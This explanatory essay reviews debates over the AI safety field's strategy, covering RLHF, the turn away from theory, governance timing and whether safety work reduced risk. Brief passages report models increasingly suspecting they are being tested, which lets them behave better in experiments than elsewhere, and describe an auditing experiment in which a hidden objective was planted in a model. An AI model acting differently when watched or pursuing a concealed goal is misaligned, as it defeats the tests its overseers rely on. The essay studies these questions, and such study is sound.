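RLHF looks better when judged by what people knew at the time. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text because its researchers realised that the method breaks down under too much optimisation, and measured how much they could apply. This surprised Ngo, who had thought that RLHF had predictably gone badly. He moved somewhat toward seeing it as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

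### Leaving the foundations behind

The researchers who turned to existing neural networks in 2016 were right about the technology, since the leading systems of 2026 descend from the models they studied. Even Ngo, who wants more work on foundations, accepts that AI has come much closer to AGI without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, as Christiano had suggested it might. Ngo also credits Christiano with predicting more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did.

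It is less clear that their methods will be good enough. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* stated that alignment is not solved and that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will behave as intended. The institute's pre-release tests suggested that several of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening. The month before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that their newest models showed more signs of suspecting they were being tested. This threatens the main advantage of working on existing systems, the ability to run experiments on them, because a model that recognises an experiment may behave better in it than elsewhere.

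Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that the situation could be a lot worse. He thinks current systems could do great damage but mostly don't. They also produce readable text that roughly narrates their reasoning, and they can help with tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Marks thinks much of this comes from building AI out of language models. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck. If language models happened to be easier to align than the alternatives, their good behaviour is weak evidence that the safety research was well chosen.

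The research agenda also stalled before it reached the methods that were supposed to justify it. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike had presented RLHF as preparation for methods that would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Ngo thinks those methods never really came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the supervision to AI. In 2023, someone who had worked on RLHF admitted that they had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and were wrong by about a factor of 100 in model size. They thought the best argument against their impact was that they could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that work better on small models.

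Marks defends working on RLHF before debate, arguing that if researchers had skipped RLHF, they couldn't have told whether debate was working or the model was simply benefiting from human judgements. He also thinks practical uses are a good way to find out which insights are real.

Ngo thinks the field gave up on theory because it misunderstood what theory was for. He says MIRI and Christiano both treated a deep understanding of intelligence as a way to build a safe AGI from scratch, which would take too long if AGI came from neural networks. But researchers could also use that understanding to align a neural network that others had built without it. He believes a few theorists, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, are making very important progress, though he finds it hard to explain why to people who don't already follow the work. Marks doubts that anyone can reliably recognise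 progress this way and suspects Ngo has fallen for an intellectual fad.

A commenter called Raemon argued more generally that the neglect was harmful. In Raemon's view, companies will work on obvious problems anyway because those problems threaten their products. If safety researchers solve them early, products improve and AI advances faster, leaving fewer years to think about problems that are harder to see. One reply was that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not frightening enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution, so there may not be enough time to solve it later.

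Theorists also had trouble funding their work. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed ways to get better results from language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group decided not to publish these ideas, because they would make AI more capable, and continued with theory. Over the next few years it struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding has grown since the start of 2026. Kulveit complained that people get almost no credit for harmful work they choose not to do.

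This is better evidence that theory was neglected than of how much harm the neglect did. Nobody can examine the results of research that was never done, and Ngo relies on his own judgement of the work rather than on a particular failure that it would have prevented. But moving 50 of the field's 600 technical researchers to theory would have reduced everything else by only about 8%. The turn to existing models looks right as a main strategy, but the field probably went further than it needed to.

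### Whether governance started too late

There is only weak historical support for the criticism that early planners left governance until it was nearly too late because they expected AGI to be decades away. Karnofsky chose a 20-year window in 2016, but he avoided publicity mainly because he feared premature regulation and a backlash from AI researchers. MIRI already thought AGI might be near and still preferred research until 2023. Karnofsky also recalled that many people with shorter timelines than his had wanted less money for policy.

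Ngo blames the field's reluctance to criticise powerful people. He was horrified to discover that he had once strongly downvoted a post criticising OpenAI, probably because he feared that the alignment community would alienate the company. He also thinks that panic about short timelines is part of the problem, and that calming down is the first step toward thinking clearly. On his account, believing that AGI was near could discourage people from confronting the companies building it, because people in a hurry want to stay close to those companies.

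Companies also discouraged public warnings. A commenter who had worked in DeepMind's communications and policy organisation from 2018 wrote that researchers who were asked about existential risk were supposed to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and turn the conversation to health or climate. The commenter said that changing this took months of internal argument, and attributed the rule to middle managers who didn't understand how near AGI might be. Belief in long timelines may therefore have done some harm, though the belief was held by company staff rather than safety planners.

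Campaigning earlier might not have achieved much. Most politicians paid little attention before ChatGPT, and a campaign in 2018 would have had no comparable product to point to. Ngo also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that willingness to pause AI will do more good later, and that a voluntary pause now could waste it. Ngo is sceptical of such reasoning. Shulman's argument would justify a delay even for someone with short timelines, but only if pausing uses up political will. A first attempt can also teach governments how to pause, or show the public that a pause is possible.

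One of Ngo's critics added that worried people inside the companies had made governance easier, because campaigners would have looked like total outsiders to politicians if no company leaders had gone on record about the danger. This argument has some merit, since the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, but those leaders were also building the technology.

Preparation is the area most likely to have benefited from an earlier start. Britain built its Taskforce within months because some people had already spent years thinking about AI governance and testing. With more such people and better methods for measuring danger, governments might have had something stronger than voluntary promises to adopt in 2023. This preparation would have been worth doing on almost any timeline.

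### Being right about AI and making it safer

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews left an effective altruism conference worried that speculation about AI would distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) called it extremely obvious that he had been wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. These groups turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He now takes the AI safety community's forecasts much more seriously, including ones he doubts. He works for Coefficient Giving, the community's largest funder.

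Several readers of Matthews thought this answered only half the question. One had considered AI a fad and now accepted that the safety community was right about AI's progress, but still doubted that the community's direct work had reduced the risk. The reader argued that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want products that nobody understands, and that popular films had spread the idea of dangerous AI decades earlier. The reader thought the movement might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and campaigns against caging hens.

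In reply, someone cited an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model and challenged teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and they succeeded. A fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The sceptical reader compared this to killing cancer cells in a dish, which is easy and is little evidence that a treatment will cure a patient. The result is also weaker evidence for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, than it first appears, because one of the three successful teams wasn't allowed to use the main interpretability tool and searched the training data instead.

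Another commenter listed achievements that depended on people willing to take less glamorous or worse-paid jobs, including better-staffed government institutes, independent testers such as METR, and training programmes for new researchers. A third pointed out that these are means of reducing risk, and that the sceptic doubted whether they had reduced any. The second commenter agreed but replied that, as of April 2026, AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the field without a result that could prove it right.

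henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, replied to Matthews that being right is sometimes worse than being wrong. A commenter on Matthews's post explained how that might have happened here. People worried about AI introduced DeepMind's founders to one another and helped launch OpenAI, and may have made the race start earlier and go faster. Even if this is true, it says little about whether further safety work is worthwhile now that the race exists.

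Ngo's readers disagreed about what to compare the field with. One thought it implausible that AI of the same ability would be better aligned if the safety community had never existed. But the same reader thought it quite plausible that alignment would be further along if safety researchers had refused to work on making AI more capable, because most of Anthropic's technical staff might then have been doing safety research. So the field can have done more good than harm and still have done much worse than it could have.

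Ngo doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He thinks it is too hard to weigh the good effects against the bad reliably, and that people easily bend the comparison toward what they already want to do, especially when it brings money and status. He therefore wants people to say in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when those beliefs prove false. One commenter objected that refusing to consider hard comparisons would rule out many good plans, and argued that the good effects of the field's work outweighed the bad by a good margin.

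Irving has since left the AI companies for the British institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Irving wrote that safety work inside those companies both makes AI safer and speeds up its development. He still thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases, but had found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.
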